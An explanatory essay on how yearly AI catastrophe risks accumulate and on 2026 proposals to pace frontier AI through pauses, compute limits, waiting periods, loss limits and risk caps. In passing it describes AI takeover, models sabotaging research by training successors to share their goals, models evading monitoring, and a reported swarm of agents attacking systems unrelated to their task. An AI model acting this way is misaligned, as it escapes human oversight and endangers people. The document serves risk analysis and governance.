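# Lowering AI catastrophe risk year by year versus ending it for good

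## Why a risk that recurs every year makes partial measures look futile

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is misaligned when it pursues goals that its developers did not intend. Some researchers fear that a capable enough misaligned system could permanently escape human control. In debates about advanced AI, "catastrophe" usually means this or something worse, though definitions vary. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) defines it as an irreversible loss of human control. The definition in *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne) includes human extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in the human population, and a future in which people can no longer make meaningful choices. It excludes a future in which AI holds political power but still lets people run their own lives.

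In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies, including senior executives, signed a statement asking the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Slowing down would be a partial measure, meaning one that lowers the risk of an AI catastrophe, or suspends it for a time, without ending it. Better testing, closer monitoring and a legal cap on risk are partial measures too. The objection to all of them is that if advanced AI carries some chance of catastrophe every year, the chances add up, so a measure that only makes each year safer seems to postpone the disaster without preventing it.

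### How yearly risks add up

The hazard rate (h) is the chance per unit of time that catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Adding up the hazard rate over a period gives the cumulative hazard (H). The survival probability, or the chance of getting through the whole period without catastrophe, is exp(-H), where exp is the exponential function. In Gan's example, a hazard rate of 0.01 a month gives a cumulative hazard of 0.12 over a year, so the probability of catastrophe is 1 - exp(-0.12), or about 11 percent. This is slightly less than 12 percent because the risk in later months counts only if catastrophe has not already happened.

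If the chance of catastrophe is 2 percent every year, the chance of surviving 50 years is 0.98 to the 50th power, or about 36 percent. (The formula exp(-H), with H equal to 1, gives 37 percent because it spreads the danger continuously over each year.) At 1 percent a year, the chance is about 61 percent. Halving the yearly risk adds about 24 percentage points to the chance of reaching year 50, which few people would call futile. Over much longer periods the advantage disappears, because survival becomes very unlikely at either rate.

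| Chance of catastrophe each year | Survive 50 years | Survive 200 years | Survive 500 years | Survive 5,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 36% | 2% | 0.004% | effectively 0 |
| 1 percent | 61% | 13% | 0.7% | effectively 0 |
| 0.1 percent | 95% | 82% | 61% | 0.7% |

If the yearly risk of catastrophe is constant, halving it about doubles the time it takes for the total risk to reach any given level. A world with a 1 percent yearly risk has about the same chance of lasting 100 years as a world with a 2 percent risk has of lasting 50. Catastrophe becomes more likely than not by year 69 instead of year 35. Even a twentyfold cut, from 2 percent to 0.1 percent, leaves less than a 1 percent chance of surviving 5,000 years.

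*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) gives the general rule that the chance of surviving forever is above zero only if the cumulative hazard over all future time is finite. A constant hazard, however small, adds up to infinity, so that chance is zero. The paper applies the rule to technology in general. If the hazard depends only on how advanced technology is, and today's hazard is above zero, then freezing technology at today's level also freezes the hazard, and catastrophe becomes certain in the long run.

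The case against partial measures assumes a risk that recurs every year, but not every AI risk does. State hazard is risk that accrues for every month in which AI of a given capability exists. Step hazard is risk that accrues with every advance in capability, however long the advance takes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom appears to have originated this distinction in *Superintelligence* (2014), according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *State vs. step risk*. Launch risk is a one-off chance of catastrophe when someone first builds or releases superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, rejects the comparison of superintelligence with Russian roulette and likens it to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal". A patient goes through such an operation once, so its risk does not recur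 each year.

### The futility argument

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. Many companies and countries will be able to build or run dangerous AI.
2. They will go on doing so year after year, with no final year in sight.
3. No safety measure brings their combined hazard down to zero. In every year it stays above some fixed minimum.
4. The cumulative hazard therefore grows without limit, the survival probability tends to zero, and catastrophe comes sooner or later.
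5. Halving the hazard leaves all of this true. It changes only the date.

Steps 1 to 3 are the premises, and the later steps follow from them. Anyone who accepts the argument will be drawn to an all-or-nothing strategy of trying to end the hazard, perhaps through a permanent ban, and will see little value in anything less.

Having more developers makes the hazard larger and harder to reduce. If ten developers each carry an independent 0.2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, the combined annual risk is about 2 percent. If nine of them became perfectly safe, the tenth would still carry its 0.2 percent, which would make catastrophe nearly certain over a few thousand years. A safety method that only the most careful companies adopt therefore doesn't lower the minimum in step 3, which depends on the least careful developer still at work.

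Step 3 also requires more than a hazard that stays above zero every year. If the hazard starts at 2 percent a year and halves every ten years, it never reaches zero, but the cumulative hazard over all future time is only about 0.29, and the chance of surviving forever is about 75 percent. The argument works only if the hazard stays above some fixed positive level, or at least falls slowly enough that its sum over time is infinite.

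### Who argues this way

Several writers make parts of this argument, usually in support of a different conclusion. Cappelen and colleagues give the fullest account of why small risks might never stop adding up. They ask how humanity could survive AI for a few thousand years and find four "survival stories": science fails to produce extremely powerful AI, humanity bans it, powerful AI turns out to have goals that leave people alive, or people detect and disable every system that aims to destroy them. They call the last of these oversight, and it is the story that long-run risk undermines.

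Cappelen and colleagues first argue that safety techniques depend on fallible bottlenecks, such as a human supervisor who can miss something or a shutdown switch that can fail. Each bottleneck lets a little risk through, and they write that small risks of destruction "will tend to accumulate over time", so surviving for thousands of years requires near-perfect safety. In response to the objection that better AI will also make better safety tools, they say they expect the race between danger and safety to fluctuate. They argue that even if safety is ahead most of the time, new capabilities will sometimes arrive before anyone knows how to control them, and enough of these episodes will add up to a high probability of destruction. They also don't expect a safe state to last, because researchers who had powerful and perfectly safe AI would probably use its safety to justify building something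 more powerful.

This is a serious but limited defence of the claim that the hazard never ends. Cappelen and colleagues conclude that oversight is "an unlikely survival story", assuming that the other three stories have already failed. But they also write that investment in tools for detecting and disabling misaligned AI "could significantly raise the chance that humanity survives", and they do not call partial measures futile. Their illustrative estimates of the chance that oversight works once the others have failed range from 5 to 90 percent. If each of the four stories has an even chance of working, given that those before it failed, the probability of destruction is 6.25 percent.

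They add that yearly risks accumulate only if those risks are not perfectly correlated. Suppose a method of control has an even chance of working completely and an even chance of leaving a 4 percent yearly risk, and nobody knows which. The risk in the first year is 2 percent, as in the earlier example, but the chance of surviving forever is 50 percent rather than zero. Much of the uncertainty about AI may be of this kind, since the same unknown facts about how AI systems behave would decide the outcome every year.

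In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, compares controlling superintelligence to building a "perpetual safety machine", which he considers as impossible as a perpetual motion machine. He says it would require writing the most complex software ever on the first try and then having "zero bugs for a hundred years or more". When Fridman suggests that defenders might anticipate attacks, as they do in computer security, Yampolskiy agrees that they can keep up for a while but says "you cannot do it indefinitely". He argues that the gap in intelligence eventually becomes too wide, and that defenders must guard every weakness because an attacker needs to find only one. In an interview with Info-Tech Research Group, an advisory firm, he repeats the comparison and puts the chance of building such a machine close to zero.

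The hazard that Yampolskiy describes rises as AI improves, which would make partial measures look weaker still. If the hazard doubled every five years, halving it would delay the danger by only five years, whereas halving a constant hazard doubles the expected time until catastrophe. But Yampolskiy does not present such a calculation. In a journal article, Yampolskiy (2022) argues that advanced AI cannot be fully controlled, which is a claim about what is possible, not about how yearly risks add up. His conclusion in the podcast, that "the only way to win this game is not to play it", implies that humanity can avoid the endless hazard by never building general superintelligence.

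In *AGI Ruin*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known pessimists about AI, comes close to the futility argument when he discusses how many actors could build dangerous AI. He argues that within two years of the leading developer becoming able to destroy the world, five others will be able to do the same. If the powerful actors all held back, they would only delay this, unless progress in both hardware and software stopped everywhere. Yet Yudkowsky does not believe that the danger must last forever. He explicitly does not claim that alignment would be impossible for a humanity with 100 years and unlimited retries. He argues instead that the first serious failure will leave no chance to try again, and that researchers are not on course to solve the problem before then. Someone who holds that view has reason to value extra time very highly, provided there is enough of it and researchers use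 it well.

### The premise that the hazard never ends

The argument depends mainly on the third premise. Having many actors and many years only multiplies whatever hazard remains. If some event ended the danger for good, the total risk would stop growing that day, and a lower hazard in the meantime would raise the chance of surviving until then. An exit is an event of this kind, such as a reliable solution to alignment.

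Supporters of the rival view argue that the risk could be ended, or at least sharply reduced, and that delay gives time for the research that would achieve this. Gan attributes a version of this view to Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who argued in September 2026 that slowing the growth of capabilities could allow an extra year or two for work on alignment, testing, and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, also recommends slowing down partly because it would increase the total effort that goes into safety during the most dangerous period.

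In the group's worked example, regulation that ties development to assessed risk is a large improvement if the danger ends within two years, but close to worthless if it lasts much longer. The example covers the period between AI that fully automates coding and AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, this period lasts 1.5 years and carries a 75 percent chance of irreversible AI takeover. The regulation lowers that chance to around 40 percent, or roughly 1 percent a month for each of three companies. At that monthly rate, the combined chance of catastrophe reaches 40 percent after about 17 months, and after ten years the chance of survival is below 3 percent.

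Gan's companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), assumes the optimistic answer. Its model counts no hazard after the end of this period, on the grounds that AI at the level of the best human experts, if people still controlled it, could help to align its successors. Cappelen and colleagues doubt this and predict that safety will sometimes fall behind. Trammell and Aschenbrenner side with the optimists on the larger point, seeing good reasons to think that humanity is passing through a "time of perils", a dangerous era that ends in either lasting security or destruction. But they also note that scholars have defended this claim surprisingly little, given its importance.

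There is little evidence to decide between the two views. According to Gan, nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the hazard, and the idea that the research could one day eliminate the hazard is an extrapolation from that unmeasured quantity. No measurement supports the claim that some hazard will always remain, either.

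## What a pause, a pacing rule, a risk cap and a ban each change

Most of the measures that companies and researchers proposed in 2026 would slow the growth of AI capability, and some would also shift computing power into safety research. Few work by cutting the yearly hazard, although the assumption behind the futility argument is that every partial measure does. A delay also gives an exit more time to happen, so an exit is more likely to come in time even if the exit rate stays the same.

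People describe nearly all of these measures as pacing. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that "no one knows what that means" and predicts that policymakers will choose a flawed version if nobody works out the details first. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, suggests asking of any proposal whether the slowdown depends on some condition, which safeguards companies must have, which inputs to AI research it restricts, and what someone must verify to enforce it.

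In an open letter in July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies asked for help building the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They left open how fast AI should advance and who should decide. About a week later, AI Futures Project published four options for pacing within the United States. The group would start with the simplest and move towards measures that are harder to run but that it expects to work better.

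### A temporary pause

The simplest option is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those used only inside a company. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to use their computing power, or compute, only for outside customers' inference, which means running models that are already trained. Any compute that customers didn't need would sit idle.

A pause stops most growth in capability while it lasts, and so most step hazard. State hazard continues because people keep using existing models. The pause adds months at today's level of danger before the more dangerous months begin. This strict form of pause also leaves no compute for safety research. AI Futures Project would prefer to allow some, but expects regulators to find it very hard to tell safety research from work that makes models more capable.

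An inspector would have to confirm that every workload serves an outside customer. A company might still let another firm use its models to generate training data and then buy the data back, so the group would forbid companies to buy AI-generated data or to train on their customers' data. It concedes that companies could stockpile data before the pause began, and that their human researchers could keep finding more efficient ways to run models. An international pause with no preparation would be cruder, since each country might have to shut down most of its AI chips for a time.

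In a much smaller pause, Anthropic has delayed pretraining of its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. (Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.) Anthropic says it will use the time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January. The delay applies only to Anthropic, so other companies are free to continue.

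### Limits on research compute

The second option lets progress continue with far less compute. Each company would have to use at least 70 percent of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for published safety research. At most 5 percent could go to making models more capable. Some safety research also makes models more capable, so AI Futures Project counted this spillover as equivalent to another 5 percent of compute when it modelled the rule.

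The pacing rule slows capability growth and increases the amount of safety research. It doesn't set safety productivity, which is how much hazard a month of that research removes.

If companies had to publish the research, auditors would not have to judge what counts as safety research. They would only check that the company had released the code and the results. A company that used this compute to improve its models would pay for all of the work but share the benefit with every competitor. But companies might keep their best algorithms out of research they had to publish, making it less relevant to the models that matter. The group would therefore start with a minimum of about 5 percent, adjust the publication rules, and raise the share later.

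By November the group had a simpler version, which Larsen and Dean (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. It puts a 15 percent cap on the share of compute that goes to capability research. They estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion (very rapid progress driven by AI improving AI) by about a year. They don't expect a year to be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to set up something more durable. In their illustration of a milder limit, capability research falls from 64 to 19 percent of a company's compute, while the share that serves customers rises from 19 to 51 percent.

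Companies would log every workload's type, model and GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour), and an independent auditor would check the log. In the fuller web version of the proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) admit that basic auditing wouldn't work against companies with a strong motive to cheat, but argue that extra measures could keep the error to about 6 percent. Lifland thinks nearly every restriction on AI research needs this kind of accounting, even one that isn't about compute, because a company could use unmonitored chips to break the rule.

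### A waiting period before AI improves AI

The third option would let a company use a model for AI research only if it had finished training that model at least nine months earlier. This would slow the feedback loop in which each model helps build the next. The effect would be greatest when progress is fast, because a nine-month-old model is then furthest behind the newest one. The rule would also address one hazard directly, by delaying when a model capable of sabotaging research is in a position to do so, for instance by training its successor to share its goals.

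In September 2026, Amodei proposed a similar rule in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. It would start by placing outside evaluators inside each company, then add common standards and limits among companies in democratic countries, and then coordination with authoritarian governments. He was persuaded because AI was speeding up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when researchers could learn little about alignment from the weak models of the time, but that today's models are an excellent subject for such research. His case therefore assumes that safety productivity has risen a great deal.

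In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. Recursive self-improvement is the loop in which AI builds better AI. Anthropic has begun with a voluntary version of the speed limit. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research on improving future ones, and Constantin reports that the wait may grow longer. Amodei proposes a legal limit of 60 to 90 days, according to Reuters, as quoted in *AI* (Parekh, 2026).

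These waiting periods would slow AI development by very different amounts. Suppose that each generation of models takes six months to build and that the newest model does all the research on the next. A 14-day wait would lengthen each generation by about 8 percent, a wait of 60 to 90 days by a third to a half, and a nine-month wait by 150 percent. The real delays would be shorter, because researchers could keep working with older models during the wait.

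Auditors would have to look at what a model was doing and decide whether it counted as AI research. AI Futures Project thinks they could learn to do this. It would like to exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop the exemptions if companies abused them.

### A limit on pretraining loss

Another way to slow capability growth is to measure capability and forbid companies to go past a certain point. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, suggests pretraining loss as the measure. Loss describes how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. It is the average of -log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token (a word or part of a word) that actually came next, so a lower loss means better prediction. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.70 corresponds to a typical probability of about 50 percent for the correct token,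 and 0.68 to about 51 percent. Perplexity is exp(loss), so a limit on one is equivalent to a limit on the other.

Developers would commit not to cross a common limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a definite milestone. One milestone Pachocki mentions is a successor to today's monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Further limits would follow. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of roughly 0.68 to 0.7, without knowing what they will be.

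This would cap one measure of capability until the milestone arrives, and nobody knows when that will be. It would also give companies a reason to work on monitoring. How soon a company reaches a given limit depends on the speed of progress, which has increased sharply. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Going from a loss of 0.70 to 0.68 would take 11 months at the old rate and about seven weeks at the new one.

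Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's loss curve, but described three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. The first is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn from rewards to solve problems and write code. A loss limit would have stopped OpenAI's GPT-4.5 before its more capable o3 model. GPT-4.5 had the lower loss but scored 137 against o3's 149 on the capability index that Anthropic uses, according to the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技 in *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026).

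The history of OpenAI's models suggests that this gap is large. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have nearly the same loss. A limit set in 2023 just below GPT-4's loss would have permitted most of OpenAI's progress up to late 2025.

The second drawback Kaplan gives is that a company could change its training to make the loss worse without making the model weaker. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would need to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out any abilities the company had hidden.

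The third is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to cause misalignment. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents. If Kaplan is right, a loss limit could slow capability growth while raising the hazard at each level of capability. He would also track how capable models are after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

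Comparing companies is also hard. Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their loss per token. Davidmanheim warns that comparing these losses directly would make Anthropic's models look closer to any fixed limit than they are. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could solve this fairly easily with a shared test set. They worry more that existing pretrained models may already be good enough for further training to turn them into superhuman AI researchers. Pachocki acknowledges the problem of progress outside pretraining and proposes limits based on perplexity "and other measurements".

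### A cap on the risk itself

The AI Futures Project's fourth option caps risk, for example at a 1 percent existential risk per company per month. The cap changes the hazard rate directly. A company could comply by slowing down, but also by using a safer but less efficient algorithm, paying for closer monitoring, or withdrawing a model that had behaved badly. A company with strong evidence of safety could move faster under the cap.

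In the group's example, the takeoff from automated coding to AI that beats top experts carries a 75 percent risk at full speed and about 40 percent under the cap. A full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months, so a 75 percent risk spread evenly over it is a hazard of about 0.077 a month. Three companies, each at the cap of 1 percent a month, would together produce about 0.03, so the cap would remove roughly 60 percent of the hazard. The group calls a 1 percent threshold enormously high. By comparison, US aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

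The risk cap does not limit how long the danger lasts, and it does little to raise the exit rate. The group notes that the cap would reward companies for keeping near-term risk low but might not reward research on long-run alignment.

Inspectors would have the hardest task here, because no instrument measures existential risk. Several outside assessors, each with the same access as an employee, would forecast the existential risk a company would pose over a coming period, and the government would take a weighted average of their estimates. The assessors would have to study the company's plans for surprises, such as a training run that produced a more capable model than expected, and judge whether its managers would follow them. The group says existing outside reviews, such as one by the evaluation organisation METR, don't give the numerical estimates such a rule would need.

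In August the group called this its best guess at the ideal system, but by the end of November one of its writers, Westover, was arguing against using a version of it yet. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) considers rules under which a company must convince auditors that a model is safe before deploying it, and must halt development if it can't. Westover objects that thieves could steal a company's algorithms even if it never deployed a dangerous model. Nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors might also approve dangerous work under pressure to let development continue.

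### A ten-year slowdown and a ban

A government acting alone can slow only the companies it can regulate. AI Futures Project estimates that domestic pacing could give the United States a year or so before China caught up, while an international agreement could provide years or even decades.

The group's own plan for such an agreement, *AI 2040: Plan A*, is a detailed scenario offered as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the US and Chinese governments act decisively and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. AI research becomes public, which makes the agreement easier to verify and removes much of the reason to compete. Engineers modify data centres so the chips can run models but not train them. The plan also includes what the group calls mutually assured compute destruction, because a large stock of unused chips could allow a very fast takeoff if the agreement collapsed.

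Plan A slows capability growth far more than any domestic rule, and the ten years it adds are meant for safety research and better institutions, which would make an exit more likely. One reader commented on the announcement that the plan still lets researchers share ideas freely, so somebody might discover an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. Someone on the group's side replied that limiting what researchers may say would also make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

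A ban differs from a pause mainly in having no planned end. The strictest proposal is Plan S, a treaty to halt the development of superintelligence. As long as everyone obeyed it, such a ban would remove launch risk, along with step hazard above the permitted level. Existing AI would still carry some state hazard, and each year there would be some chance that a government or company broke the ban or that the ban collapsed. Inspectors would have to account for large stocks of AI chips everywhere, including "dark compute" that countries had kept out of the agreement.

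### Objections to who would set the pace

Each of these measures gives somebody power over a valuable industry. AI Futures Project worries most about this with a risk cap. A compute limit applies to all frontier companies equally, and a breach is fairly easy to prove. But a risk estimate is a matter of judgement, so a government could use it to punish a company it disliked, and nobody could show that the assessor had been biased. Companies would also pressure assessors.

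Leaving the pace to the companies raises different problems. Amodei says that some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult and would need government support. Larsen and colleagues note that Pachocki doesn't say who would decide whether a company had crossed a loss limit. A company that leads by example also chooses its own standards, which may be too low. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers Anthropic's safety standards "still woefully inadequate" and argues that by trying to set standards from the front of the field, the company also speeds up the race to superintelligence.

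Amodei would divide the power. Outside evaluators would work inside each company, much as some bank supervisors do. In passages Mowshowitz quotes with approval, Amodei adds that federal law should mainly set a minimum that states could exceed, and that obeying it should not protect a company from being sued for harm. He still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that the United States should pause as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international agreement, because making the risk very small will take many years.

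The table compares the main measures by the quantities they change.

| Measure | Hazard rate | Pace of capability | Safety research | Chance of an exit | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Stops most of the rise; risk from existing models remains | Close to zero | More time, little or no compute | Higher only if research continues | Until training resumes |
| Compute minimums (70 and 25 percent) | Lower only indirectly | Slower | More compute, with published results | Higher if the research works | As long as the rule applies |
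| Waiting period (14 days, 60–90 days or nine months) | Delays the risk of sabotage by new models | Slower, most of all when progress is fast | More time | Higher if researchers use the time well | Restarts with each new model |
| Limit on pretraining loss | Could rise at a given capability if companies turn to reinforcement learning | Slower in pretraining only | Rewards work on monitoring | Higher if monitoring improves | Until the monitoring milestone |
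| Risk cap (1 percent per company per month) | Lower directly | Slower where speed adds risk | Rewards near-term safety work | Little direct effect | As long as the rule applies |
| *AI 2040: Plan A* | Delays the risk from superintelligence | Much slower | About ten more years | Higher; this is the plan's main purpose | 2030 to 2040 in the scenario |
| Ban on superintelligence | No launch risk while everyone obeys | Zero above the permitted level | Much more time | Depends on what people do with the time | No planned end |

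## Deciding whether risk grows with time, with capability or with a single launch

Suppose a rule makes AI development take twice as long, and nobody uses the extra time to make AI safer. If the danger comes from models already in use, the rule raises the total risk, because people live with those models for longer. If the danger comes from each new advance, the total stays the same. If advances are more dangerous when they follow one another quickly, the rule lowers the total. An assessor has to decide what the risk grows with before valuing any slowdown.

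### Adding up state and step hazard

Divide the climb from today's AI to some more capable AI into levels. Every month spent at a level adds that level's state hazard, and every move to the next level adds a step hazard once. The cumulative hazard (H) is the sum of the two:

H = (state hazard per month × months at that level, summed over levels) + (step hazard, summed over advances)

Gan derives the same result for capability that rises smoothly. Let s be the state hazard per month at a given level of capability, k the step hazard per unit of capability gained, and v the speed, in units gained per month. The hazard rate is then s + k × v. Crossing a short stretch of length d takes d/v months, so the stretch adds (s + k × v) × d/v, which equals s × d/v + k × d. The speed cancels out of the second term, so going half as fast doubles the state hazard of the stretch but does not change its step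 hazard.

The invented numbers below are for two developers who move through four capability levels without learning anything about safety on the way. The fast one spends six months at each level and finishes in two years, while the slow one spends twelve months at each and finishes in four.

| Level | State hazard per month | Added in 6 months | Added in 12 months | Step hazard of leaving the level |
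|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.012 | 0.024 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.005 | 0.030 | 0.060 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.010 | 0.060 | 0.120 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.020 | 0.120 | 0.240 | 0.14 |
| Total | | 0.222 | 0.444 | 0.30 |

The fast climb has a cumulative hazard of 0.522, which gives a 41 percent chance of catastrophe. The slow climb has a cumulative hazard of 0.744, which gives a 52 percent chance. The two risks would be equal if what people learned by going slowly removed about 30 percent of the slow climb's hazard.

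The added risk also depends on the level at which the slow developer spends the 24 extra months. Spending them all at level 1 would add only 0.048 to the cumulative hazard, compared with 0.48 at level 4.

Gan finds the same pattern in a scenario that starts from a 75 percent risk over an 18-month takeoff, with half of the hazard coming from state and half from steps. Suppose safety research achieves nothing. Cutting capability research from 50 to 7.7 percent of compute stretches the takeoff to 30 months and raises the risk by 5.4 percentage points, to about 80 percent. Forcing companies to do their research with much older models raises it by 16.8 points, to about 92 percent. Both rules delay the takeoff by a year, but the compute limit slows progress most at the start, when models are least dangerous, and the rule on older models slows it most near the end. A third rule, which takes compute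 for safety research only from customers, changes neither the pace nor the risk. Gan proves more generally that a fixed limit on research compute raises the total risk of the takeoff whenever there is some state hazard and research teaches little or nothing.

These comparisons all count risk up to the same capability and assume that the danger ends there. Counting up to the same date can reverse the result. Suppose the fast developer in the invented example reaches the top after two years and the danger continues at level 4's state hazard. By the end of year four, another 24 months at 0.02 per month bring the cumulative hazard to about 1.0, or a 63 percent chance of catastrophe, against 52 percent for the slow developer. Slowing down adds state hazard only if the state that follows the top level is safer than the ones before it.

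### Where the distinction comes from

Asteroids are a standard example of a state risk, which grows with time. The chance that one of a given size hits the Earth by 2030 is higher than the chance that one does so by 2029, so people have a reason to escape such a risk sooner. The entry on *State vs. step risk* finds no such presumption for or against delaying a step, and gives AI as perhaps the clearest example of a step risk. According to *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021), "step risk" is the term in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and the philosopher Toby Ord later called it "transition risk".

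According to *Superintelligence 27*, a discussion of part of Bostrom's book, he thought fast progress in computer hardware was undesirable largely because he judged the state risks of a world without advanced AI to be low compared with the step risk of building it. He was judging a world before advanced AI. Companies have since put very capable models into wide use, so some of the risk from AI itself now accrues by the month. Gan assumed, rather than estimated, an equal split between state and step risk.

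### Why faster growth can be safer

The best-known argument that slowing down can backfire is about technology in general. In the December 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate which minimises cumulative risk is usually above zero and may easily be high. Below that rate, faster growth makes people richer and safer.

An earlier version, from December 2024, explains the reasoning with a hazard curve, which plots the hazard rate against time. The area under the curve is the cumulative hazard. Trammell and Aschenbrenner first suppose that the hazard rate depends only on how advanced technology is. Faster growth then takes the world through the same hazard rates in less time, which narrows the curve and shrinks the area under it. A sudden leap from one level of technology to another removes the part of the curve between those levels.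 People living through the leap might see the hazard rate jump and conclude that growth had made the world less safe, even though the cumulative hazard had fallen.

They illustrate this with a hypothetical setback that returns the world to 1924. The hazard rate might be lower than today's, but people would have to live again through the past century's nuclear standoffs and biological dangers.

If the area under the curve is infinite, a temporary acceleration can't make long-run survival possible, but a permanent one sometimes can by making the area finite. Faster growth doesn't raise the long-run risk in either case, but it can make catastrophe happen sooner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept in their conference slides that concern for the short term can be a reason to slow technology.

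The result depends on two strong conditions, one of which is that everything affecting the hazard, both dangerous and protective technologies, speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that speeding up vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may well do more good than changing the pace of all research. A rule that slows AI capability while safety research continues is also selective, so their result doesn't count against it.

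Faster growth can also raise the total risk if protection improves with time rather than with technology. They give an example in which the hazard rate is the level of technology multiplied by a safety factor that falls as 1/(1 + t)², where t is time. If technology grows as the square root of 1 + t, the cumulative hazard is 2 and the chance of surviving forever is about 14 percent. If it grows as (1 + t) to the power 1.5, the cumulative hazard is infinite and the chance is zero, because the safety factor falls too slowly to offset the growth in technology. AI would resemble this case if treaties, trained inspectors and engineering standards took the same number of years to put in place however fast the models improved.

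### What happens when policy responds

Trammell and Aschenbrenner then let a planner choose how much of the consumption that technology makes possible to give up for safety, for example by banning a risky process or paying for pandemic monitoring. New technology always raises the hazard rate unless the planner gives up more. But as people get richer, they have more to lose from a catastrophe and value an extra dollar less, so the planner spends more on safety. The hazard rate rises and later falls. They call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the pattern in which pollution first worsens and then improves as countries grow richer.

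Whether the risk falls fast enough depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At γ = 1, doubling a person's consumption halves the value of the next dollar. The chance of surviving forever is above zero only if γ is greater than 1. In that case, faster growth lowers the cumulative hazard by shortening the time spent at each level of technology. It also makes the expected future richer and so more worth protecting, which can justify stricter policy today.

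In the simulation, where γ is 1.5 and today's hazard rate is about 0.1 percent a year, the chance of long-run survival is about 65 percent. Leaping ten years ahead raises it by about 0.7 percentage points. A new one-off risk of just over 1 percent would cancel that gain, and many forecasts of AI risk are far higher than 1 percent. The leap improves the odds of survival in the simulation, but the gain is little reason to hurry a technology that might carry a large risk of its own.

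All this assumes that the planner balances safety against consumption optimally. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that bad enough policy could overturn the result, and they cite Shulman and Thornley, who argue that governments' actual response to existential risk is far from optimal. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also warn against reading their paper as a case against regulation, since much of the benefit of growth in their model is that it brings strict regulation sooner.

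### When going faster makes each advance more dangerous

So far the step hazard has been the same at any speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner relax this assumption by letting the hazard rate from new advances depend on speed raised to a power, ζ. Doubling the speed multiplies the monthly hazard by 2 to the power ζ but halves the number of months. If ζ is 1, the two effects cancel. If ζ is below 1, going faster lowers the step hazard, and if ζ is 2, doubling the speed doubles it.

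Nobody has measured ζ, but a value above 1 is plausible for AI. Evaluators who can study one new model properly in six months may miss something if three are released in that time, and a fault in one model may pass to its successors before anyone finds it.

With ζ equal to 2, the fastest climb in the invented example is no longer the safest. Finishing in one year gives a cumulative hazard of about 0.71, because step hazard doubles to 0.60. Two years gives 0.52, as before, and four years gives 0.59, because the added state hazard exceeds the reduction in step hazard. The safest climb takes about 2.3 years.

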